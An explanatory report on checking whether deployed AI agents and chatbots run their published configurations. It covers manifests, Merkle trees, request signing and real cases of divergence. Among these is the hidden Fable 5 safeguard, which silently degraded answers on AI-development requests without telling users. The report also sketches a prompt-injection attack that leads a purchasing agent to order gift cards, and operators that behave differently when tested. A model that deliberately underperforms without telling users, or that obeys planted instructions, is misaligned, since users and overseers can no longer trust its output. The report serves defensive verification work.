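# Verifying that a deployed AI agent runs the configuration it claims

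## What does an agent claim about itself, and what counts as checking it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Agents place orders, book services and write to other agents, often with nobody watching each step. The people and systems that deal with an agent must decide how far to rely on what it sends them. They usually have only the operator's account of whom the agent acts for, which model and instructions it runs, and whether any of that has changed. Verifying this account means finding evidence for it that does not depend on the operator's word.

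Four parties take part. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator runs the agent and controls its instructions, tools and keys. The provider serves the model the agent calls, and may also be the operator. The recipient is the website, person or other agent that receives the message.

As an example, a design studio (the principal) lets a software firm (the operator) run an agent that buys the studio's supplies and may spend up to $500. The firm has no language model of its own, so the agent calls one that a provider serves over the internet. The agent sends an online shop (the recipient) an order for $480. The shop wants to know whether the studio will honor the order, while the studio's auditor wants to know whether the agent that placed it was the one the firm had described.

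### Three separate claims

The authority claim is that the agent sent this message with the principal's permission. Here, that means the order came from the firm's agent and the studio had allowed that agent to spend the money. The configuration claim is that the active configuration is the published one. An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour and is fixed before a request arrives, including its model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its instructions and its tools. The comparison claim is that somebody can compare the agent's state on two dates and find what differs. An agent's state is its configuration plus what it has accumulated in use, chiefly its memory. The state may change a lot between the two dates, since a good purchasing agent, for example, would learn of new suppliers over six months.

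Any one of these claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose the studio's permission is valid and the firm's key signed the order, but the provider has quietly moved the firm's requests to a cheaper model and nobody recorded last month's memory. Only the authority claim holds. Or suppose a stranger copies the firm's published instructions and tools and calls the same model. The stranger runs exactly the published configuration, but has no permission from the studio and no history to compare. Finally, suppose the firm keeps accurate records in January and June. An auditor can compare them, but finds that on both dates the agent ran a model other than the published one, under a permission the studio had withdrawn the previous year.

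Existing tools deal mostly with authority. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the standards for identifying agents and concluded that all of them authenticate a "container", such as a token or a certificate, but not the "content", meaning the weights, the instructions and the intent behind the next action. For example, under A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, each agent has an Agent Card, which Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe as a structured list of its capabilities and authentication requirements. The operator can sign the card, which shows who wrote it but not whether it is accurate. No third party vouches for the model behind the card, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, so an operator can publish whatever card it likes.

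### The parts of a configuration

The firm describes its agent in a manifest, a structured list of parts. The purchasing agent's manifest has seven.

| Part | What it fixes | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The dated version of the weights | Files on the provider's server |
| Precision | How many bits store each weight | The provider's server |
| Serving software | How the model runs, including the routing rules that pick a model for each request | The provider's server |
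| System prompt | Standing instructions, including the $500 limit | A file at the firm, sent with each request |
| Tool list | Product search, shopping basket, payment | A file at the firm, sent with each request |
| Guardrail | A separate filter that blocks orders above $500 | The firm's server |
| Memory | Notes on past orders and suppliers | The firm's database, which changes in use |

The first six parts make up the agent's configuration, and the seventh, memory, completes its state. The firm can inspect the last four parts directly but relies on the provider for the first three. If the developer has released the model's weights, the manifest can identify the actual files. If the weights are secret, the manifest can list the model snapshot only by a name that includes a date.

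Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, calls a deployed model "a name behind an API", the interface through which programs call a service. A provider can store the weights at lower precision, add a default system prompt or change how long the model reasons before it answers. The caller can't see these changes directly, but some affect the bill. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) when sending a one-line question to Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. The surplus was the same on every message, which suggests that a fixed block of text was added before the caller's. Parikh could not read that text or tell whether it was added by the developer or by OpenRouter, the intermediary that passed on the requests.

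So the firm may keep its system prompt in a file that never changes, send the file faithfully, and still not know everything the model receives. It may also not know the settings chosen for each request, such as the reasoning level, when the caller leaves them to the provider's default. Parikh queried 15 endpoints (providers' addresses for a model) offering DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of them, on 38% at one, and on none at the other three, so a manifest that named the model but omitted this setting would fit all 15.

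### Asking the agent

The easiest check is to ask the agent which model it runs. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" through their APIs, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8.0%) gave the exact model. Another 43.6% gave only the vendor or model family, and 12.8% only the generation or series. The rest were wrong: 10.4% gave the wrong model from the right vendor, and 25.2% named a different vendor. Consistency did not show that an answer was correct, since Claude-Sonnet-5 answered GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered gpt-4o-mini in all ten of their trials. Yan and colleagues scored the answers against the model name in each API request, which assumes that the providers served the models they advertised. A few mislabelled endpoints could have distorted the count, but they could hardly explain the 25.2% of answers that named a different vendor.

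A language model cannot inspect its own weights or the server it runs on. When asked what it is, it answers from its prompt and its training text, which contains a great deal about other models, so it may misidentify itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) introduced the term "model identity confusion" for this error and cited Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, which had appeared to credit OpenAI as its developer.

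A system prompt can override what a model learned in training about its own identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) added one line to GPT-4o's system prompt and then had it assign pronouns to the names GPT and Gemini. When told, truthfully, that it was ChatGPT, the model paired "me" words with GPT and "them" words with Gemini in 98% of its choices. When told that it was Gemini, it did so in 6%. The operator of a deployed agent writes its system prompt, so the party whose claim needs checking can also determine what the agent reports about itself.

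Developers may be making models' self-reports more accurate. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, hiding the question about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model directly stated a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain assumed that models answer adequately when asked directly, which seems too generous given the 8.0% above. Even if a model were perfectly trained to report its identity, the operator could still change the answer before it reached the shop. A surprising answer is at most a reason to investigate further. One endpoint that Parikh tested under the name Llama 4 Maverick identified itself as Gemma 4, which was worth taking seriously because the billed token counts also matched Gemma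 4's.

### Digests, signatures and trees

Better evidence starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. Changing any bit of the input changes the digest. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from NIST, the US standards institute, lists three properties such a function needs. It must be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), to recover an input from its digest (preimage resistance), or to find a second input that matches the digest of a given one (second preimage resistance).

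The hash function property that matters depends on who is cheating. An outsider who wants to substitute a different system prompt for one whose digest the firm has already published must find a second input with that same digest. The firm has an easier task because it writes both prompts. It can search for any two that share a digest, publish the harmless one and run the other. Only collision resistance protects against this. NIST rates the collision resistance of the widely used SHA-256 at 128 bits, meaning that finding a collision takes about 2^128 attempts. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits, and NIST has disallowed it for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

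A digital signature ties data to a key. The firm signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that a recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, so the shop could take a disputed order to an arbitrator. A valid signature does not make a manifest true, although the signer can no longer easily disown it.

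Anyone who copies a signed order for $480 can send it again. A nonce, a random value used only once, prevents this. The shop sends the agent a fresh nonce, the agent includes it in what it signs, and the shop rejects any order containing an old nonce. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft internet standard in which the agent signs the method, address, timestamp and nonce of every request, so a thief who steals only the access token can't use it.

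A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. The firm may prefer to keep its system prompt private, since a shop that knew the spending limit could raise its prices to match. It can publish the prompt's digest and later show the prompt to an auditor, who hashes it and checks that the result matches the published digest. A digest alone hides a long text fairly well, but it hides a short entry such as numerical precision poorly. Precision has only a few usual values, so anyone can hash each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the firm can hash the entry together with a long random string and disclose both at the audit.

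The firm's seven parts give seven digests, which a Merkle tree combines into one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the construction for public logs of website certificates. The log hashes each entry to get a leaf, then hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, level by level, until a single digest, the root, remains. It adds different prefixes to the data for leaves and upper nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.

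Four leaves are few enough to work through by hand if a toy function replaces SHA-256. The numbers 12, 8, 30 and 45 stand for the model snapshot, precision, serving software and system prompt. The digest of an entry x is the remainder when 10x + 1 is divided by 97. The digest of a pair is the remainder when 3 × left + 5 × right + 2 is divided by 97.

```
                 k = 70
              /          \
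         g = 91          h = 56
         /    \          /    \
     a = 24  b = 81  c = 10  d = 63
       |       |       |       |
      12       8      30      45
```

The first leaf, for instance, is 10 × 12 + 1 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 97, and the root is 3 × 91 + 5 × 56 + 2 = 555, which leaves 70. If the firm edits its system prompt so that 45 becomes 46, digest d changes to 73, h to 9 and the root k to 29, while a, b, c and g stay the same. An auditor who kept only the old root can tell that something changed, and one who also kept the leaves can tell that it was the system prompt. The toy function has only 97 possible outputs, compared with 2^256 for SHA-256, so a cheat could find a collision in seconds. For example, 142 has the same digest as 45.

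The full manifest extends this tree to the right. Hashing the tool list and guardrail together gives digest i, and memory has its own leaf, j. Hashing i with j gives l, and hashing k with l gives the root. The firm signs the root with the date and publishes it. Memory changes with every order, so the root does too, even when the configuration stays the same. Hashing k and i together gives a digest of the configuration alone, because they cover the six parts other than memory. The firm can also prove that a single entry belongs to the tree without disclosing the rest.

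Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not that the machine loaded the file. Evidence of loading has to come from elsewhere, such as attestation. An attestation is a signed report, normally rooted in hardware, of which software a machine loaded. For the three parts on the provider's server, the firm's digests may cover only names and declared values.

### Four adversaries

How useful a check is depends on who might be trying to defeat it. In the mildest case, the firm makes an honest mistake, such as improving its system prompt and forgetting to publish a new manifest. Because nobody is hiding anything, hashing the file in use and comparing the result with the published digest finds the mistake.

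A provider cutting costs is harder to catch. It may serve a different model, or a cheaper version of the same one, under the advertised name, which is called model substitution. Providers have a real incentive to do this, since Parikh found that prices for the same open model differed up to thirtyfold among providers on OpenRouter. The firm's signature doesn't help, because the firm is also deceived and signs its manifest in good faith. But a provider trying to save money has little reason to spend more on deception than the deception saves, so a check can work by making cheating expensive.

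A dishonest operator holds the signing keys, writes the system prompt and publishes the manifest. It can sign a manifest for one configuration and run another, or switch to the published configuration whenever it suspects a test. Anything the operator produces alone is therefore suspect, including its digests and logs, so a sceptical recipient needs evidence from hardware, a provider or a record-keeper that the operator does not control.

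The last adversary is an outsider, who has two ways in. One is to steal a key. Kurtz and Krawiecka call API keys a primary target of state-sponsored theft because they give lasting and often broad access, and Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. A thief with the firm's signing key can send orders from any program, and the signatures will verify even if that program doesn't match the published manifest.

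The other way is to hijack the agent without touching the keys. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker plants instructions on a product page that lead the agent to order $480 of gift cards when it reads the page. The order carries the right signature and stays under $500. The weights, system prompt and tools still match the published ones, and a comparison with last month's state would show at most a new line in the agent's memory.

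## When have running systems differed from what was published?

In the best-documented cases, the company that had described a system also changed it, through a bug, a policy or an employee's edit. Each company was both operator and model provider, so there was no third-party host that could have substituted a different model. Most of these systems are chatbots, but they have the same parts as the purchasing agent.

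### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, who wrote that the company did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

In early 2025, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but its answers then softened. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI later admitted that a system prompt change had shielded both men, and blamed the February change on a former OpenAI employee. A dated public copy of every prompt would have revealed the new instruction the day it took effect.

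Grok's answers stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In tests that April, the chatbot still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning (further training of the weights) or an adjustment to the output probabilities. Different search results could have had the same effect, so the tests don't prove that xAI used a hidden control, but an unchanged prompt is still poor evidence that the rest of the configuration is unchanged.

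In the second incident, on 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, with passages about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, documented the pattern that day, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or specify what they had changed.

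Outsiders therefore had to rely partly on Grok for the wording of the prompt. The Decoder reproduced Grok's own recital, which included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The Decoder thought this instruction might also explain why Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll on 15 May, a link that xAI neither confirmed nor denied. A model can read its prompt, unlike its weights, but its recital can still contain invented text. A log of deployed prompts, signed by each reviewer and impossible for the employee to edit, would have shown the wording and the time of the change. An automatic alert for unsigned entries could have flagged the change before Toler noticed anything.

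xAI promised tighter review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share files along with the history of changes to them. The published history failed within two months. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI's retrospective blamed a system prompt that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison compared the retrospective with the public history and found that the sentence had never appeared there. xAI was updating the files by hand, and he recommended a system that publishes each new prompt automatically as it goes live. That would prevent forgetfulness. It would not stop a dishonest operator, who also controls the publishing script.

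The same post by Willison shows why apparent concealment should be interpreted cautiously. It began with an anonymous report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison then added that the refusal might be a display bug, and that text that looked like Heavy's prompt might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by searching the web. He could not confirm either possibility.

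xAI's public edit history worked well when the company kept it current. On 15 July, Willison (2025), in *xAI*, linked to recorded edits that the company had made in response to two newer problems. Anyone could see that xAI had added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and had later appended "even when asked" to a separate instruction about searching for its own identity.

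One of the edited files has a name ending in ".j2", which usually marks a template. A template is a text with gaps that software fills in when a request arrives, so publishing it does not determine what the agent receives. Suppose the purchasing agent's system prompt reads "Never spend more than LIMIT on one order", and the firm's software replaces LIMIT with a number from a database. The published file has the same digest whether that number is $500 or $5,000. A gap can also hold whole paragraphs, such as notes from memory or descriptions of tools. To cover the inserted text, the firm would have to hash the finished prompt for each request as well as the template. Finished prompts often contain customers' details, so the firm would publish a commitment to each prompt and open it only for an auditor.

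### ChatGPT's safety router

Paying ChatGPT users choose a model from a menu, which implies that the chosen model will answer. In September 2025, some of them found that a different model was answering certain messages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was testing a router that could send a single message to a stricter model and then return to the user's chosen one. Users identified one replacement as "gpt-5-chat-safety". One user, Lex, published a technical review reporting that harmless but emotional messages, and questions about the model's own persona, also triggered the switch.

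OpenAI had partly disclosed the router in a blog post that month, which announced routing for moments of "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a wider trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", only after the complaints. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off and had no clear sign of when it happened. Some subscribers also alleged that the replacement models were inferior, but this has not been confirmed.

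According to Turley, users could learn of a switch by asking ChatGPT which model was answering, but Yan and colleagues found this kind of self-report unreliable. If each message had been labeled with the model requested and the model that answered, users would have seen any switch immediately.

OpenAI may already record both the default model and the model that actually responds. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a translator described noticing a sudden change in tone and then exporting their ChatGPT data. The export listed GPT-5.5 Thinking as the default model and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the "resolved" model on every message. OpenAI's support staff told the translator that an internal team was reviewing the case but gave no explanation. This is one user's unproven report, and the "resolved" field might not mean what its name suggests,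 but the export is more specific evidence than an impression that the style had changed.

### Anthropic's bugs and the changes to Claude Code

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several makes of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs in a postmortem that September. From 5 August, a router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. After a routine load-balancing change, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug, a misconfiguration on other servers, put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes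 made a server drop the most probable next token.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's own evaluations detected them. The symptoms differed between types of server, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, and its account of the bugs describes no deliberate swap. All three faults belong in the serving-software row of the manifest, and a digest of the weights would have revealed none of them. If each answer had carried an identifier for the server type and software version, engineers could have sorted the complaints by identifier and seen the pattern much sooner.

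Anthropic faced another wave of complaints in early 2026, this time about its programming agent, Claude Code. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had quietly rolled out changes that developers said made the tool perform worse. User reports don't measure performance, though statistical tests on outputs can sometimes confirm a drop. A dated manifest covering the tool's model, instructions and default settings would have let developers check whether anything had changed before arguing about the effects.

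### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but more safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for misuse. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three subjects they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It said that flagged requests would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic would tell the user every time. Having a second model answer a request that the first declines or that a filter blocks is called fallback.

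Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document on the models' testing and safety, described a fourth safeguard that the announcement left out. This safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests under its own name, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

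The passage named three possible methods, and each would leave a different trace in a manifest:

- Anthropic could modify the prompt, which would change the digest of the finished prompt but not of the template.
- It could apply steering vectors, numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. These leave the prompt and the weight files intact, so only an entry for the serving software could reveal them.
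- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and can store them in a separate file. The digest of the main weight file would still match.

Willison credits Jonathon Ready with spotting the paragraph about the safeguard in Fable 5's system card. Nobody seems to have discovered the safeguard from the model's answers. Goldman reports that within hours of the release, researchers and developers were objecting that a user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could give. For a researcher this is worse than a refusal, because an experiment might fail because of either the idea or the safeguard.

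In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower, raise fewer false alarms, and be ready sooner. The company concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 10 June, a day after the launch, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

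News accounts disagree about what Anthropic reversed. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation, while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes requests quietly rerouted to a lesser model. The original passage contradicts both, because it lists distillation among the visible safeguards and rules out fallback for the hidden one. The system card's changelog for 11 June also introduces fallback as part of the replacement. A later section describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

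The card's cover is still dated 9 June, but the original description is gone. Although Anthropic openly logged the revision, readers have to find the old wording in Willison's post or, in part, in Gizmodo. If Anthropic had published a cryptographic hash of the card at launch, anyone could confirm that a saved copy was the original. To detect the safeguard itself, users needed a notice on each weakened answer, but Anthropic had deliberately withheld those notices.

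### How Anthropic labels fallback

The notice now depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps the switch is automatic, and in June help text quoted by Constellation Research, Anthropic promises both a notice and a label naming the model that answered. According to the system card, when the request comes through the API, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason for the refusal. A developer can opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch.

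Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to newer models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, after a switch the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results.

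This last detail matters a good deal for agents. If the purchasing agent ran on such a model with fallback enabled, text on a product page could switch it to another model halfway through an order, even if nobody had typed a sensitive request. The firm would receive the label because it called the API, but the shop would see only the order unless the firm passed the label on.

The manifest also has to name the fallback model, because that changes too while the published name stays "Fable 5". In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests, and reported that a retrained classifier had cut such fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Yet *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5 through the API.

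### What fallback did to benchmark scores

In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, so Fable 5's safeguards probably explain most of the gap between them. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Anthropic had announced that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that was an average over all kinds of use.

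*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how outside evaluators scored Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite index, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

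Both GPQA figures are correct, but they describe different configurations. The higher one is for Fable 5 together with Opus 4.8, and the lower one is for Fable 5 with its classifiers and no substitute. Neither measures the ability of the weights alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks where Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference cannot be attributed to the change of model alone. Evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two groups because Claude Code had recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer.

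The AI Security Institute's software now stores the model requested and the model that answered for every response, and it counts the fallbacks for each test item. Without fallback, a refusal typically scores zero, like any wrong answer, unless the evaluator sets the software to stop on refusals. Independent testers also had little time, because Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export control directive. It later restored access to Fable 5.

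### Sorting the causes

| Case | Cause | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Unauthorised change | xAI's account |
| Grok, text missing in July 2025 | Error or undisclosed policy | Willison's comparison, which shows the gap but not the reason |
| ChatGPT routing | Disclosed policy for acute distress, undisclosed for wider topics | OpenAI's blog post and Turley's later statements |
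| GPT-5.5 export | Unproven | One user's report |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | Error | Anthropic's postmortem |
| Claude Code changes | Undisclosed policy | Goldman's report |
| Fable 5, visible fallback | Disclosed policy | Anthropic's launch announcement |
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | Disclosed policy, applied without notice | The original system card |

The remedy depends on why the running system differs from what was published. Routinely comparing the system with its manifest can catch many errors. If the difference comes from a disclosed policy, each affected answer needs a label, because users can't tell from a paragraph in a long document which answers the policy changed. If the policy is undisclosed, users need evidence that the company does not produce alone.

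Unauthorised changes are the hardest to classify from outside. When a prompt changes without an announcement, the public can't tell whether an employee broke the rules or a manager approved the edit and later disowned it. In both Grok incidents, the only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. Approval records would be better evidence if someone outside the company received a copy of each before the new prompt went live.

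## Which operator sent this message?

Users of Grok, ChatGPT and Claude knew which company ran the system because they had gone to that company's app or API. But the shop receives its order over the open internet, so it must work out whose agent sent the order before it can hold anyone to a manifest.

Websites have long relied on three identifiers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains why each suits agents badly. The first is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself. Any program can copy another's string. Sites also use it to decide how to display a page, so an agent that drives Chrome may need to present itself as Chrome. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, requests from OpenAI's agent can carry a generic Chrome-like string.

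The second identifier is an IP range, a block of network addresses. If the firm rents its servers, the cloud company owns the addresses, so they do little to distinguish the firm from other tenants. A dedicated block is expensive and may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

The third is a shared API key, a secret that the firm would agree on with the shop and send with each order. The firm would have to agree on a separate key with every shop, because any shop could use a common key to pose as the firm at the others. Both sides know the key, so either could have written a disputed order, which makes the key poor evidence before an arbitrator.

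### Signing one order

Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, uses digital signatures instead. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

The firm generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a reserved path on its domain. The agent then signs each request and attaches three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request. The Signature header holds the signature. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers (the covered components), the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. Signature-Agent gives the address of the directory. When the shop first sees this address, it fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

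For the $480 order, the agent might sign the following:

| Signed item | Value | Required by the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (the site addressed) | shop.example | Yes, or the full address |
| Signature-Agent | firm.example | Yes |
| Created | 12:00:00 | Yes |
| Expires | 12:01:00 | Yes |
| Key identifier | Digest of the firm's public key | Yes |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Yes |
| Method | POST (the request submits data) | No |
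| Path | /orders | No |
| Content digest | Digest of the order form | No |
| Nonce | 7f3a | No |

We can work through the arithmetic with the toy hash function from the manifest example and a toy version of RSA, a common signature algorithm. The firm's public key is the pair 187 and 3, and its private key is 107. The order form contains only the amount, 480, whose toy digest is 48. Suppose everything else in the table reduces to 38. The rule for pairs gives 3 × 38 + 5 × 48 + 2 = 356, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 97. To sign, the firm raises 65 to the power 107, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, which is 10.

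The shop receives the order with the signature 10. It computes 65 from the order, as the firm did. Then it uses the public key to compute 10³ = 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 187. The two results match, so the signature is valid. A forger could factor 187 into 11 × 17 and derive the private key, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time.

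### Altering and replaying the order

Suppose an attacker between the agent and the shop changes the amount to $490. The digest of the order form is now 51, but the content digest in the request is still 48, so the shop rejects the order. If the attacker also replaces the content digest with 51, the signed items reduce to 80, but the signature still yields 65, so the shop rejects this order too. The attacker would need the private key to produce a signature that yields 80.

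This protection depends on what the agent chose to sign. If it signs only the required items, anyone who obtains the headers can attach them to a different order, for any amount, and the signature will verify until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours away. They made the content digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and computing a digest would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. A shop that accepts orders should require the digest.

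In practice, signers include more than the minimum. Willison published the headers of a ChatGPT agent request from August 2025. The signature covered the authority, method and path, included a nonce and expired after exactly one hour. There was no content digest, but this matters only for requests that submit data.

Replay is harder to stop because the attacker changes nothing. A copy of the $480 order sent at 12:00:30 has the right digest, a valid signature and 30 seconds left before it expires. The shop will accept the copy as a second order unless it has already recorded nonce 7f3a. A shop with several servers has to check and record each nonce in a single step, or two copies that reach different servers at the same moment will both pass. After 12:01 the shop will reject the copy as expired, so it can delete the nonce.

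The draft lets each site decide whether to enforce nonces. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, which handles traffic and checks signatures for many websites, doesn't look for repeated nonces, so it suggests an expiry time of about a minute. A minute is long enough to duplicate an order, so a shop behind Cloudflare still needs its own check.

A careless shop can also credit a valid signature to the wrong operator. Suppose a rogue operator publishes its own key on its own domain, and the shop stores the key after an ordinary visit. The operator signs an order with that key but names firm.example in the Signature-Agent header. If the shop looks up keys by their identifier alone, it finds the rogue operator's key, verifies the signature and attributes the order to the firm. The firm can't detect or prevent this, because the shop never consults the firm's directory.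 Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key together.

### Standing and use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft as a working group document on 1 September 2026, according to the draft's revision record, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption makes the text the group's starting point, not a finished standard. The group is behind schedule, since its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set April 2026 as the date for submitting the specification for approval. The charter also limits the work to sites meant for human readers. It excludes programming interfaces and messages between agents, so the work would not cover an order that the firm's agent sent directly to a selling agent.

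Companies deployed the protocol before its text was final, and versions now conflict. The September draft requires signers to write the Signature-Agent header as a labelled list. Cloudflare's guide for signers, *Web Bot Auth*, states that Cloudflare's servers reject that form and accept only the older one, a single quoted address. Until this changes, an agent that follows the draft exactly will fail verification at every site that relies on Cloudflare's check.

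Among the signers, OpenAI has the clearest documentation. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the product's cloud browser signs its requests and that the keys are at chatgpt.com. According to Rijo, Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the scheme experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Meta started signing requests around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome found signatures on few of the Muse agent's requests.

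Cloudflare and the web hosting company Vercel both support Web Bot Auth as verifiers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also use it to authenticate shopping agents, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*.

Many agents still send no signature. In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post by the security company Akamai, Maynard notes that OpenAI's Dots agent signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to switch to their own computer if a site blocks the cloud browser, so a shop can receive both signed and unsigned requests from the same agent. Amazon removed Muse from its store on 20 September and complained that the agent had not identified itself. But a shop can't infer much from a missing signature, since most ordinary web requests have none either.

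### Agent cards and workload identities

A signature identifies a web address, but the shop may want to know more about whoever is behind it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an operator can list its name, a contact address, the purpose of its agent, how many requests to expect and where to find its keys. All the fields are optional. If the card contains keys, the draft recommends signing it.

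Like the Agent Card in Google's A2A protocol, this card is only the operator's description of itself, even if it is signed. The proposed fields also omit the model, the system prompt and the tools. The firm could add a field for the digest of its manifest, but programs that read the card must ignore fields they don't recognise, so the field would be useful only once the shop's software supported it.

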